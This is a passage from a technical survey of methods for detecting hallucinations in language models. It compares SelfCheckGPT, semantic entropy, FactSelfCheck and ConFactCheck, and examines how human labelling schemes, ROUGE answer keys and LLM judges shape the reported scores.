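Because most of the sentences were false, guessing would already score well, and the prompt version's 93.4 is only 76% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Thirty-two passages that GPT-3 made up entirely, containing 276 of the false sentences, also raised the score, since samples are especially likely to conflict when the model has no information about the subject.

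The harder subset leaves out those passages, and the detector must find only the major inaccuracies, which make up 485 of the remaining 1,632 sentences. The prompt version scored 53.2 here, or 33% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. This test is harsh in that it treats the other 1,147 sentences as correct, although 631 of them contain minor errors. A detector scores lower if it rates a sentence with a minor error as more suspect than one with a major error, even if a user would want to know about both.

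Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, used a later dataset that is closer to ordinary use. They took 460 answers that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written to varied requests for information, and generated 20 samples for each. Human annotators had found errors in 21.7% of the 5,660 sentences. The prompt version scored 46.9 at finding these errors, which is 32% of the way from guessing to a perfect score and close to its result on the harder subset of biographies. The NLI version scored only 32.6, or 14% of the way, compared with 72% on the biographies. The samples may explain some of this decline, because the version of GPT-3.5 that wrote the original answers was no longer available and Sawczyn and colleagues had to use a newer one.

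The passage-level correlation of 78.3 is good evidence that the prompt version can rank passages by accuracy. The 32 invented passages may have raised the correlation, since they all have the worst possible human score. GPT-3's own word probabilities gave a lower correlation, 57.8. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA's probabilities for GPT-3's text instead, the correlations ranged from −23 to 36, depending on how they combined the probabilities.

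### Cost, samples and access

Comparing 1,908 sentences with 20 samples each takes 38,160 calls to the judge. Manakul and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $200 with GPT-3 as the judge and $20 with ChatGPT, at 2023 prices. Generating the samples costs extra, because the model has to write 20 more passages for each passage being checked. The NLI version replaces the judge with a much smaller model but needs the same samples.

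Fewer than 20 samples are often enough. With ChatGPT as the judge, cutting the number from 20 to 4 lowered the passage correlation only from 78.3 to 76.5. Sawczyn and colleagues found that most of the improvement on the biographies came from the first five samples. But on their own dataset, the scores for finding false sentences fell as they added samples. They suspect the measure is partly responsible, because a detector that gives every sentence the same score can still get a high area under the precision-recall curve. With only one sample, the prompt version gives nearly every sentence a score of 0 or 1, so many sentences are tied.

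The choice of judge matters too. With four samples, GPT-3 reached a correlation of 73.1 when it judged its own text, about three points below ChatGPT. The two judges gave the same answer for 82% of 7,632 pairs of sentences and samples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63. In 2023, weaker models such as LLaMA couldn't do the task. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) later ran the prompt version on the same biographies with open models of only seven and eight billion parameters. The areas under the precision-recall curve were 90 and 92, close to the original 93.4.

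SelfCheckGPT also needs access to the model that wrote the text, and that model's outputs have to vary. Samples generated at temperature 0 would be almost identical to the main answer, so every sentence would score close to 0 whether or not it was true. The method isn't suited to text of unknown origin, because samples from a different model mainly show what that model tends to write.

### Semantic entropy

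Counting how often answers differ is hard because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed measuring differences in meaning instead of wording. Its measure, semantic entropy, is low when nearly all of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing and high when they have many different meanings.

To calculate it, a program samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in its group. The semantic entropy of a question x is then

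SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x), summed over the meanings c

In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model is asked for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If these count as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33

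which better reflects how little the model is wavering.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version of semantic entropy that works without probabilities. It uses the share of samples in each group of answers with the same meaning, so ten answers with one meaning have an entropy of 0 and ten answers with ten meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30.

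Unlike a SelfCheckGPT score, semantic entropy is calculated for a question rather than for a particular answer. In the example, the entropy is 0.33 whether the user received "Paris" or "London". SelfCheckGPT would compare "London" with the samples and give it a score of about 0.9. Semantic entropy is therefore better suited to deciding which questions a model should decline than to finding the false sentence in a text.

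Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and simple arithmetic, with six open models that have since been superseded. Using ten samples per question, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer, reached 0.691. Showing the model its own alternative answers and asking whether the main one was true reached 0.698.

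Grouping samples by meaning can go wrong. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Kuhn and colleagues had checked their grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it 93% to 96% accurate, depending on the dataset.

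Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant in one sample and a similar but wrong one in the next. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently.

Farquhar and colleagues changed the method for long texts. If a model rewrites one sentence of a biography several times, one version may cover the person's family and another their profession. This variation can look like uncertainty about the facts when it is only uncertainty about what to mention. They therefore split the biography into claims and have a language model write questions to which each claim could be the answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the program calculates the entropy of these answers together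 with the original claim. For Malvoy, the question might be what she did in her spare time. If the model always answers that she kept bees, the claim passes, even if no other sample of the full biography mentions bees.

In a small test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this procedure detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. More recent evidence suggests that the signal weakens within a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared false claims that began a run of errors with false claims that directly followed another false claim. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the second kind, although it was almost four times as common.

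### FactSelfCheck and ConFactCheck

A SelfCheckGPT score covers a whole sentence, so it can't show which part is wrong. FactSelfCheck, the method that Sawczyn and colleagues developed, breaks the main answer into triplets like those in RefChecker and scores each one. Its simplest version extracts triplets from every sample as well, using the same names for people, places and relations, and counts how often each fact f recurs:

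H(f) = 1 − (number of samples containing f) / (number of samples)

In the Malvoy example, two of the five samples give Tromsø as the destination, and two give 1960 as the year. Each fact therefore scores 0.6, whereas the sentence that combined them scored 0.8 because only one sample had both. Two other versions use a language model to judge whether each sample supports the fact, based on either the sample's triplets or its text. The program scores a sentence by taking the average or the maximum of its facts' scores. The maximum worked better, as might be expected, since one false fact makes a sentence false.

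FactSelfCheck did about as well as SelfCheckGPT at judging whole sentences. On the GPT-3 biographies, its best version scored 92.5, against 93.6 for SelfCheckGPT with the same Llama judge. On the newer dataset, its best version was slightly better than SelfCheckGPT at finding false sentences (48.5 to 46.9) but worse at finding true ones (80.2 to 88.4), where guessing scores 78.3.

The advantage appeared for single facts. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o check 5,488 facts from the biographies against Wikipedia and treated its labels as correct. SelfCheckGPT did not score individual facts, so they gave each fact the average score of the sentences it came from.

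| | FactSelfCheck | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| False facts flagged, out of 3,705 | 3,530 | 3,503 |
| True facts left unflagged, out of 1,783 | 951 | 570 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 5,488 | 4,481 | 4,073 |
| Balanced accuracy | 74% | 63% |

SelfCheckGPT gave 4,073 correct verdicts, only 368 more than flagging every fact would have produced. FactSelfCheck caught almost the same number of false facts, and nearly all of its lead came from raising fewer false alarms. It still flagged 47% of the true facts, compared with 68% for SelfCheckGPT. GPT-4o labeled the facts using Wikipedia, so these figures measure agreement with its labels rather than with human ones.

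Fewer false alarms make the flags more useful for correcting text. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to fix the biographies from memory, then had it judge the results against Wikipedia. Without hints, 23% of the corrected sentences were factual, compared with 25% when GPT-4o received a list of suspicious sentences and 31% when it received a list of suspicious facts.

Checking each fact instead of each sentence can take more model calls. A typical biography in the test had 8 sentences and 23 facts. With 20 samples, SelfCheckGPT needs 8 × 20 = 160 calls to the judge, whereas the version of FactSelfCheck that checks facts against the samples' text needs about 470. The version that only counts recurring triplets needs about 30, but it was less accurate on the biographies.

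Gupta and colleagues' ConFactCheck picks out key facts in an answer, such as names and dates, writes a question about each and puts it to the model at a low temperature. This tests consistency by changing the question instead of randomly sampling new versions of the whole answer. In their example, a model lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When prompted separately for the years, it gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the method flags the original list.

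If the answers match, ConFactCheck also checks the probabilities of the five most likely words or word fragments at each step of the new answer. If these are close to equal, the model was nearly guessing, and the method flags the fact anyway. With Llama 3.1 on one set of questions, this second step raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 56 to 66. Because of this step, the full method needs output probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

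On short factual questions, ConFactCheck needed 3.8 calls on average, while SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples. With Llama 3.1, ConFactCheck took 9.5 seconds per question, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT. Across three sets of questions and two models, it beat SelfCheckGPT's prompt version in three of the six comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. On the longer GPT-3 biographies, it scored lower with both models, 86 against 92 with Llama and 85 against 90 with Qwen.

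Some of ConFactCheck's apparent mistakes were problems with the dataset's labels. One model correctly identified the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952, when it was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date, but this counted as a false alarm because the label covered only the building's name.

### Sampling from reasoning models

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so every extra sample takes a lot of compute. A model may also consider and discard alternatives within a single chain, so the final answers could agree more often without being more accurate. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement still indicates which answers are right. They gave three open reasoning models 17 sets of mostly multiple-choice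 questions, then compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with the confidence the model stated when asked for a number. The table gives each signal's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, multiplied by 100.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other STEM subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
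| Agreement | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Average of both | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |

Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. One likely reason is that two samples can only agree or disagree, so many questions tie on agreement, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Agreement was more informative than stated confidence on law questions and difficult competition mathematics, but not in every subject. In a separate comparison with one of the models, agreement was a much weaker signal after long reasoning than after short reasoning.

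These were exam questions with one correct answer, so the results may not carry over to biographies or reports. Comparing the reasoning itself is also difficult. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that a detector that appears to evaluate chains of reasoning may actually be using cues in the final answer.

A detector's effectiveness also depends on the kind of task and the model under test. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found this across 16 detectors, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, and 17 datasets that ranged from trivia to summaries, code and software tool use. Detectors with access to a model's internal states could score higher, but not reliably. Much of the computation often went into gathering evidence, such as extra samples, before scoring began.

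## Human labels and the automatic judges that replace them

To test a detector, researchers need to know which statements are false, and they usually start by asking people. The answers depend on what researchers ask people to label, which categories they offer and how they settle disagreements. SelfCheckGPT and FActScore differ on all three.

Manakul and colleagues had annotators label whole sentences in biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators labelled a sentence a major inaccuracy if it was entirely invented and unrelated to the subject, a minor inaccuracy if it was on topic but contained something false, and accurate otherwise. Of the 1,908 sentences, 201 were labelled by two people, and the researchers used the harsher label when the two disagreed.

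Min and colleagues had freelance fact-checkers label individual claims as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The fact-checkers had first passed a two-hour qualification test, and two of them checked each claim in a tenth of the material. Min and colleagues didn't use a label for partly true sentences because they thought it could be subjective and lead to low agreement.

### How the scheme changes the rate

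Suppose a biography has ten sentences with four claims each. Four sentences are correct, five contain one false claim each, and one is entirely invented.

| What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|
| Each false claim | 9 of 40, or 22.5% |
| Each sentence with any false claim | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Each sentence, with half weight if partly false | 3.5 of 10, or 35% |
| Only sentences that are wholly invented | 1 of 10, or 10% |

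The hallucination rate for the GPT-3 biographies has a similar spread, depending on how minor inaccuracies are counted. Manakul and colleagues counted only major inaccuracies for the harder subset, which gives a rate of 39.9% of sentences. They gave minor ones half weight for the passage scores, which raises the rate to 56.4%, and full weight for the main sentence test, which raises it to 73.0%.

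The harsher-label rule also raises the rate of inaccurate sentences. If two annotators each mark 70% of sentences as inaccurate and their kappa is 0.748, they disagree on 10.6% of the sentences. Treating every disputed sentence as inaccurate gives a rate of 75%, and treating every one as accurate gives 65%. In the GPT-3 dataset, the rule probably added only about half a point to the overall rate because so few sentences had two annotators, but it held those sentences to a stricter standard than the rest.

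For the 201 sentences each labeled by two annotators, kappa was 0.595 with three categories and 0.748 after merging major and minor inaccuracies. If these sentences had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the annotators chose the same label for about 73% of them and agreed on whether there was any error in about 90%, so most of their disagreements were about how serious an error was.

In the FActScore study, raw agreement was 96% on InstructGPT's biographies, 90% on ChatGPT's and 88% on PerplexityAI's. The same kind of estimate gives kappas of roughly 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its fact-checkers seem to have agreed more than SelfCheckGPT's annotators did when choosing among three labels, but not clearly more than those annotators did on the simpler question of whether something was wrong. The smaller units may have helped, although the texts and the annotators also differed.

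FActScore's "irrelevant" label covers two different problems. Some irrelevant claims elaborate on a false one, such as a description of a television show in which Ylona Garcia never appeared. Others are about the wrong subject. One biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes instead, and all four claims in the sentence about his career were marked irrelevant. Sentences about the wrong subject appeared in 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies, compared with 0.5% of InstructGPT's and 1.3% of ChatGPT's, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the prompt. Someone who asked about John Estes might well call the whole passage a hallucination, even if every claim in it is true of William.

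### Annotator mistakes and debatable claims

Min and colleagues also sorted the disagreements between their fact-checkers by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of a fact | 21% | Whether Chadwick Boseman was a producer, given that he produced one music video |
| Subjective claim | 21% | Boseman became a pioneer |
| Inference needed | 16% | The cricketer Jack Leach "has since" joined England's Test team, when Wikipedia is unclear about the date |
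| How strictly to judge | 11% | Leach made his Test debut in March 2018, when Wikipedia dates only his call-up to that month |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | Tim Fischer's term as ambassador begins in 2008 in one place and 2009 in another |
| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |
| Annotator's mistake | 21% | Leach bats left-handed, which a table in another article mentions |

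The first four causes, which account for about 70% of the disagreements, involve judgments that are open to debate. Even careful annotators would disagree about them unless the instructions settled each kind of case in advance. The percentages are rough, since they match a sample of only 19 disagreements, four of them mistakes.

The fact-checkers agreed on about 91% of claims. If the shares in the table are typical, around 6% of all claims were debatable, and disagreement revealed a mistake in another 2%. The true number of mistakes must be higher, since two people can make the same one and most claims had only one annotator. In a separate check of PerplexityAI's biographies, Min and colleagues found that a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* had been mislabeled. As with Leach's batting, the evidence was on a less obvious Wikipedia page. The newspaper's article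 mentioned Arbore, but his own article didn't mention the newspaper.

These disagreements limit what a detector's score can show. A detector that matches one fact-checker's labels on 91% of claims does as well as a second fact-checker would. A higher score might mean the detector is more accurate, or only that it shares the first fact-checker's habits.

People agree much more when they have a fixed answer to check against. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for systems that detect hallucinations in Arabic. One of its datasets, HalluScore, has 827 questions with verified answers and supporting evidence. Two annotators checked 17 models' answers against this material, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

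Even here, the labels depend on the labeling rules. One question is when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. The reference answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. The answer "In the year 1945" received the label "hallucinated" because it accepted the false premise, even though the year was right. A wrong answer that expresses uncertainty counts as an error rather than a hallucination.

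The competition's second dataset, HalluTruthQA, has a different rule, under which an answer is hallucinated if it contains any incorrect or unsupported claim, even when its main conclusion is right. As in the GPT-3 biographies, agreement fell as the categories became finer. Kappa was 0.92 for the yes-or-no label, 0.86 when annotators also sorted hallucinations into broad types, and 0.80 for narrower types.

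Two of the competition's four subtasks combined the datasets for training. In the one that tested detectors on new questions, the winner's AUROC fell from 0.94 on a mixed development set to 0.77 on a test set drawn only from HalluScore. Alansari and colleagues attribute such drops to HalluScore's questions, which its creators chose because they often cause hallucinations. The different labelling rules may also have contributed, since a detector trained on both datasets had to learn two definitions.

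### When the labels are wrong

Some researchers have rechecked human labels that an automatic method disagreed with. In 2024, Wei and colleagues ran SAFE, their search-based checker, on about 16,000 claims from the FActScore study and compared its verdicts with the human ones. SAFE and the humans agreed on 72% of the claims. Wei and colleagues then checked a random 100 of the disagreements themselves and found that SAFE was right in 76 cases and the human annotators in 19. They describe these annotators as crowdsourced, although Min and colleagues had hired freelance fact-checkers.

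If the same shares hold for all the disagreements, and SAFE and the humans were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of claims and the humans on about 23%. But the adjudicators were SAFE's own developers, and they used the whole web, as SAFE does. The fact-checkers had judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim, so one who correctly rejected a claim missing from Wikipedia would be marked wrong if the adjudicators found it elsewhere. Nobody rechecked the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the humans agreed. The study is good evidence that SAFE can apply its own standard for less than a twentieth of the cost of human labelling, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate than people who have the same sources and instructions.

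*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) applied a similar check to benchmarks for automatic fact-checkers. Language models helped pick out suspicious examples from those where at least one model had disagreed with the human label. Five of the paper's authors then examined the model's reasoning. The paper lists 117 examples as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68, about a fifth of the total, as errors by the model.

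The search deliberately looked for disputed examples, so this doesn't mean that a third of the labels in such benchmarks are wrong. It would also have missed any mistake the models shared with the human annotators. The adjudicators were judging an argument a model had already made, which may have swayed them, and their own agreement was only 52.4%. The researchers put the ambiguous examples into a separate dataset, GrayFacts, and corrected the label errors in the rest to create ClearFacts. A detector will probably score better on ClearFacts than in ordinary use, which includes ambiguous claims.

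Label errors can also spread from older datasets to the benchmarks that copy them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found some errors of this kind in a study of seven benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. A question that strong models often get "wrong" and weak ones get "right" may have a bad label. Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to build an indicator of such labels. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

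Researchers also reuse labels when they test hallucination detectors. In 2025, FactSelfCheck and ConFactCheck still used SelfCheckGPT's 2023 labels for biographies written by GPT-3, so any mistakes in those labels affect the results of all three methods.

### Answer keys based on word overlap

Labelling by hand is too slow for tests with thousands of answers. Many studies instead use questions with known answers and let a program decide whether the model's answer matches. A common choice is ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the share of the model's answer that this sequence covers, recall is the share of the reference answer it covers, and the score is their harmonic mean. Answers that score below 0.3 usually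 count as hallucinations.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives several examples of ROUGE mislabeling answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". Only one of the reply's twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the score is 0.15, which is low enough for ROUGE to count the reply as a hallucination. Another model says that a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has "23 episodes" when the reference answer is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes.

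If the reference answer is a single word, a correct reply of n words that contains it once scores 2/(n + 1), so the reply passes only if it has five words or fewer.

The researchers compared ROUGE with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, then chose "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to questions that people had typed into Google, with a kappa of 0.799. The annotators were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers. The paper gives only summary statistics, but these counts reproduce all of them:

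| | ROUGE | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged, out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers flagged, out of 130 | 100 | 24 |
| Precision | 40% | 74% |
| Kappa with the human labels | 0.14 | 0.72 |

ROUGE and the judge both caught 96% of the hallucinations, but ROUGE wrongly marked 77% of the correct answers as hallucinations, compared with 18% for the judge. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which is the reverse of what the paper's figures show. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both error rates are probably higher than on a random sample.

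### How the key changed the detectors' scores

The researchers then tested detectors on answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to about 11,600 questions from three datasets, using each key in turn. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across ten sampled answers, and eRank measures how spread out those representations are. The table shows each detector's average AUROC when the prompt contained no example answers.

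| Detector | Llama, ROUGE key | Llama, judge key | Mistral, ROUGE key | Mistral, judge key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

For both models, answer length was the best detector when detectors were scored against ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy was best when they were scored against the judge's labels. eRank, which the researchers had adapted themselves, looked promising until they stopped relying on ROUGE. They present it as an example of how poor labels can mislead people who develop detectors.

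Among the established detectors, perplexity had the largest drop, with its AUROC falling from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to the Google questions. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score and about three quarters of the detector's margin over random guessing. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher with the better key, so the paper's conclusion that all methods dropped steeply is too strong.

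It may seem odd that such a bad key made detectors look good. Random mistakes in a key would have the opposite effect. Suppose a key is right about a share a of the answers it flags and a share b of those it passes, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the sample of 200 answers, a was 0.40 and b was 0.91 for ROUGE. If ROUGE's mistakes were random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.59. Many detectors scored far higher because the mistakes weren't random. ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong, and some detectors give long answers high scores, so they get credit for making the same mistakes as ROUGE. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The researchers confirmed the effect by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Four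 repetitions added no information but raised the AUROC on the Google questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

The judge's mistakes also lower the measured AUROC. With the judge's figures from the same sample, the formula turns a true AUROC of 0.80 into 0.71. The judge should make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, but its errors may still account for part of the apparent drop in detectors' performance.

Length was still somewhat informative when the judge supplied the labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. This doesn't seem to hold for long texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) tested length on answers of roughly 740 tokens that a web-search checker had labeled. The AUROC was 0.59 for one model and 0.52 for another.

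Part of ROUGE's problem is the fixed cut-off of 0.3. ROUGE's raw score predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, higher than BERTScore and three other automatic measures. ROUGE therefore ranks answers fairly well, but the right cut-off depends on how wordy they are. Showing the models five examples of brief answers reduced the problem. Replacing ROUGE with the judge then lowered eRank's average AUROC for Llama from 0.707 to 0.678, compared with a drop from 0.765 to 0.638 without the examples.

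### The key and the hallucination rate

The method used to label answers also affects how accurate the model appears. Without example answers, Mistral answered 7.8% of the Google questions correctly when scored by ROUGE and 39.0% when scored by the judge. The same answers therefore gave a hallucination rate of either 92% or 61%.

The way refusals are counted can also change the hallucination rate substantially. With example answers in the prompt, Llama declined 692 of the 3,610 Google questions, and the judge marked 29.2% of all its replies as correct. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, which gives a rate of 71%. Treating them as acceptable answers would give 52%, and leaving them out, as FActScore does, would give 64%.

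### LLM judges checked against people

Two studies from 2026 checked other judges that compare short answers with a reference. Fujikawa and Sato used GPT-5 mini to label the data for their detector and tested it on TruthfulQA, a human-labeled set of questions about common misconceptions.

| | Human label: incorrect | Human label: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 869 | 83 |
| Judge: correct | 4 | 897 |

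The judge agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of these 1,853 answers. It accepted 4 of the 873 incorrect answers (0.5%) and rejected 8.5% of the correct ones. The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incomplete.

The sample originally had 2,000 answers. Whenever the judge called an answer hallucinated, it checked again from its own knowledge, and Fujikawa and Sato discarded the answer if the second verdict was "factual". This removed 147 answers. The judge's accuracy before the filtering was between 88.3%, if its first verdict was wrong on all 147, and 95.7%, if it was right on all of them. The published figure is therefore near the top of the possible range. Among the study's main datasets, the same filter removed about 3% of the answers in TriviaQA but between 18% and 25% in SQuAD.

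The judge's 8.5% false-alarm rate on TruthfulQA also cannot be used to correct results on other data. On TriviaQA, the judge marked only 7.6% of one Llama model's answers as hallucinated. If it had wrongly rejected 8.5% of the correct answers, that figure would have been at least 8.5%, even if the model had made no mistakes. The false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower on TriviaQA. Fujikawa and Sato limit the 95.3% figure to TruthfulQA.

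Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested GPT-4o as a judge in two languages. They took 60 answers each from TruthfulQA, an Arabic translation of it and HalluScore. The judge had labelled half of each 60 as hallucinated. A bilingual annotator then labelled all 180 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 91.1% of them (95% confidence interval 86.7% to 95.0%, kappa 0.82).

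The labelling was blind, so the judge's verdicts couldn't influence the annotator. But with only one annotator, we can't tell how many of the 16 disagreements were the judge's mistakes and how many were debatable. The instructions also differed slightly. The judge had to accept any answer that expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", while the annotator had to accept answers that were accurate and relevant.

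Judges have a harder task when they check claims from longer texts against search results. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two people confirmed far fewer of VeriScore's rejections than of its acceptances. That result covers only the claims they agreed on, so it leaves out many of the debatable ones. They also checked a language model's labels for whether claims were relevant to the prompt, and confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. In a third set of labels, which used Wikipedia as the source, they confirmed 76% of "supported" verdicts and 78% of "unsupported" ones.

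Much of the difficulty in automatic judging is finding the evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their ChatGPT judge. In 21 cases, the Wikipedia passages it received contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In five, the judge answered wrongly when given other passages along with the relevant one, but correctly when given the relevant one alone. In two, the claim made no sense out of context, and in another the human label was wrong. In the remaining case, the judge had the right passage and still got the answer wrong.

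## The methods compared on the same human labels

A detector's score depends on the texts and labels in the test, so comparing a SelfCheckGPT result from one paper with a FActScore result from another can't show which method is better. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 make a fairer comparison by running both methods on the same texts and checking them against the same human labels. This design removes differences in base rate and labelling scheme, but it can still favour one method. If the annotators relied on the same evidence as that method, they may agree with it even where both are wrong.

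### Self-checking on the FActScore biographies

Min and colleagues adapted SelfCheckGPT to atomic claims. They used Inst-LLaMA to compare each claim with several samples from the model that wrote the biography, and accepted or rejected the claim by majority vote. They tested this on InstructGPT and ChatGPT but not on PerplexityAI, because its answers varied too little. They also used Inst-LLaMA to judge the same claims with Wikipedia passages and with no evidence.

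Checking claims against Wikipedia passages gave an F1 score for finding unsupported claims of 78.7 on InstructGPT's biographies and 61.9 on ChatGPT's. Self-checking scored 66.0 and 48.4, lower than the 71.4 and 58.3 that flagging every claim as unsupported would have scored.

That last result says more about F1 than about self-checking. If a share b of the claims is unsupported, flagging everything gives a precision of b and a catch rate of 1, so

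F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

The scores of 71.4 and 58.3 imply that about 56% of InstructGPT's claims and 41% of ChatGPT's were unsupported. When so many claims are unsupported, a detector can get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. Self-checking did well at leaving supported claims unflagged, but F1 doesn't count those correct decisions.

Another table in the same appendix appears to average the F1 for unsupported claims with the F1 for supported ones. On this measure, flagging everything drops to 35.7 and 29.1, while self-checking scores 68.0 and 61.9. If both tables come from the same runs, the two sets of scores are enough to work out the approximate catch and false-alarm rates:

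| Method | InstructGPT: F1 | Catch rate | False alarms | ChatGPT: F1 | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 71.4 | 100% | 100% | 58.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Judge with no evidence | 61.2 | 60% | 45% | 52.2 | 59% | 47% |
| Self-checking | 66.0 | 56% | 16% | 48.4 | 38% | 13% |
| Judge with Wikipedia passages | 78.7 | 70% | 10% | 61.9 | 50% | 8% |

By these estimates, the judge given passages accepted 56.5% of InstructGPT's claims and 74.4% of ChatGPT's. It gave the two models FActScores of 56.6% and 75.4%, so the estimates are probably close.

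Self-checking was informative but weaker than the judge with passages. Its balanced accuracy was about 70% on InstructGPT and 62% on ChatGPT, compared with 80% and 71% for that judge and 50% for flagging everything. It missed most of ChatGPT's unsupported claims. On ChatGPT's biographies, it still beat the judge with no evidence by about six points of balanced accuracy, although its F1 was lower. The judge with no evidence got its higher F1 by flagging about half of all claims.

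The size of the gap may depend on which model is the judge, since weaker models such as LLaMA had failed at this task in tests by Manakul and colleagues. Min and colleagues report self-checking only with Inst-LLaMA, so we can't tell from their study how much a stronger judge would have improved the results.

The prompt also affected the results. In another version, the judge turned each claim into a question, answered it from the evidence and compared the result with the expected answer. On the averaged F1, self-checking and checking against Wikipedia passages then tied at 65.3 on InstructGPT, and self-checking led by 63.2 to 58.2 on ChatGPT. Min and colleagues attribute this to vague questions. For the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the question was about his job and the answer was "Vice President", so the judge rejected the claim, although both descriptions are correct. A poor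 prompt can therefore eliminate the advantage of reference checking. The true-or-false prompt worked better with the passages on both models, so its results are more relevant to choosing a method.

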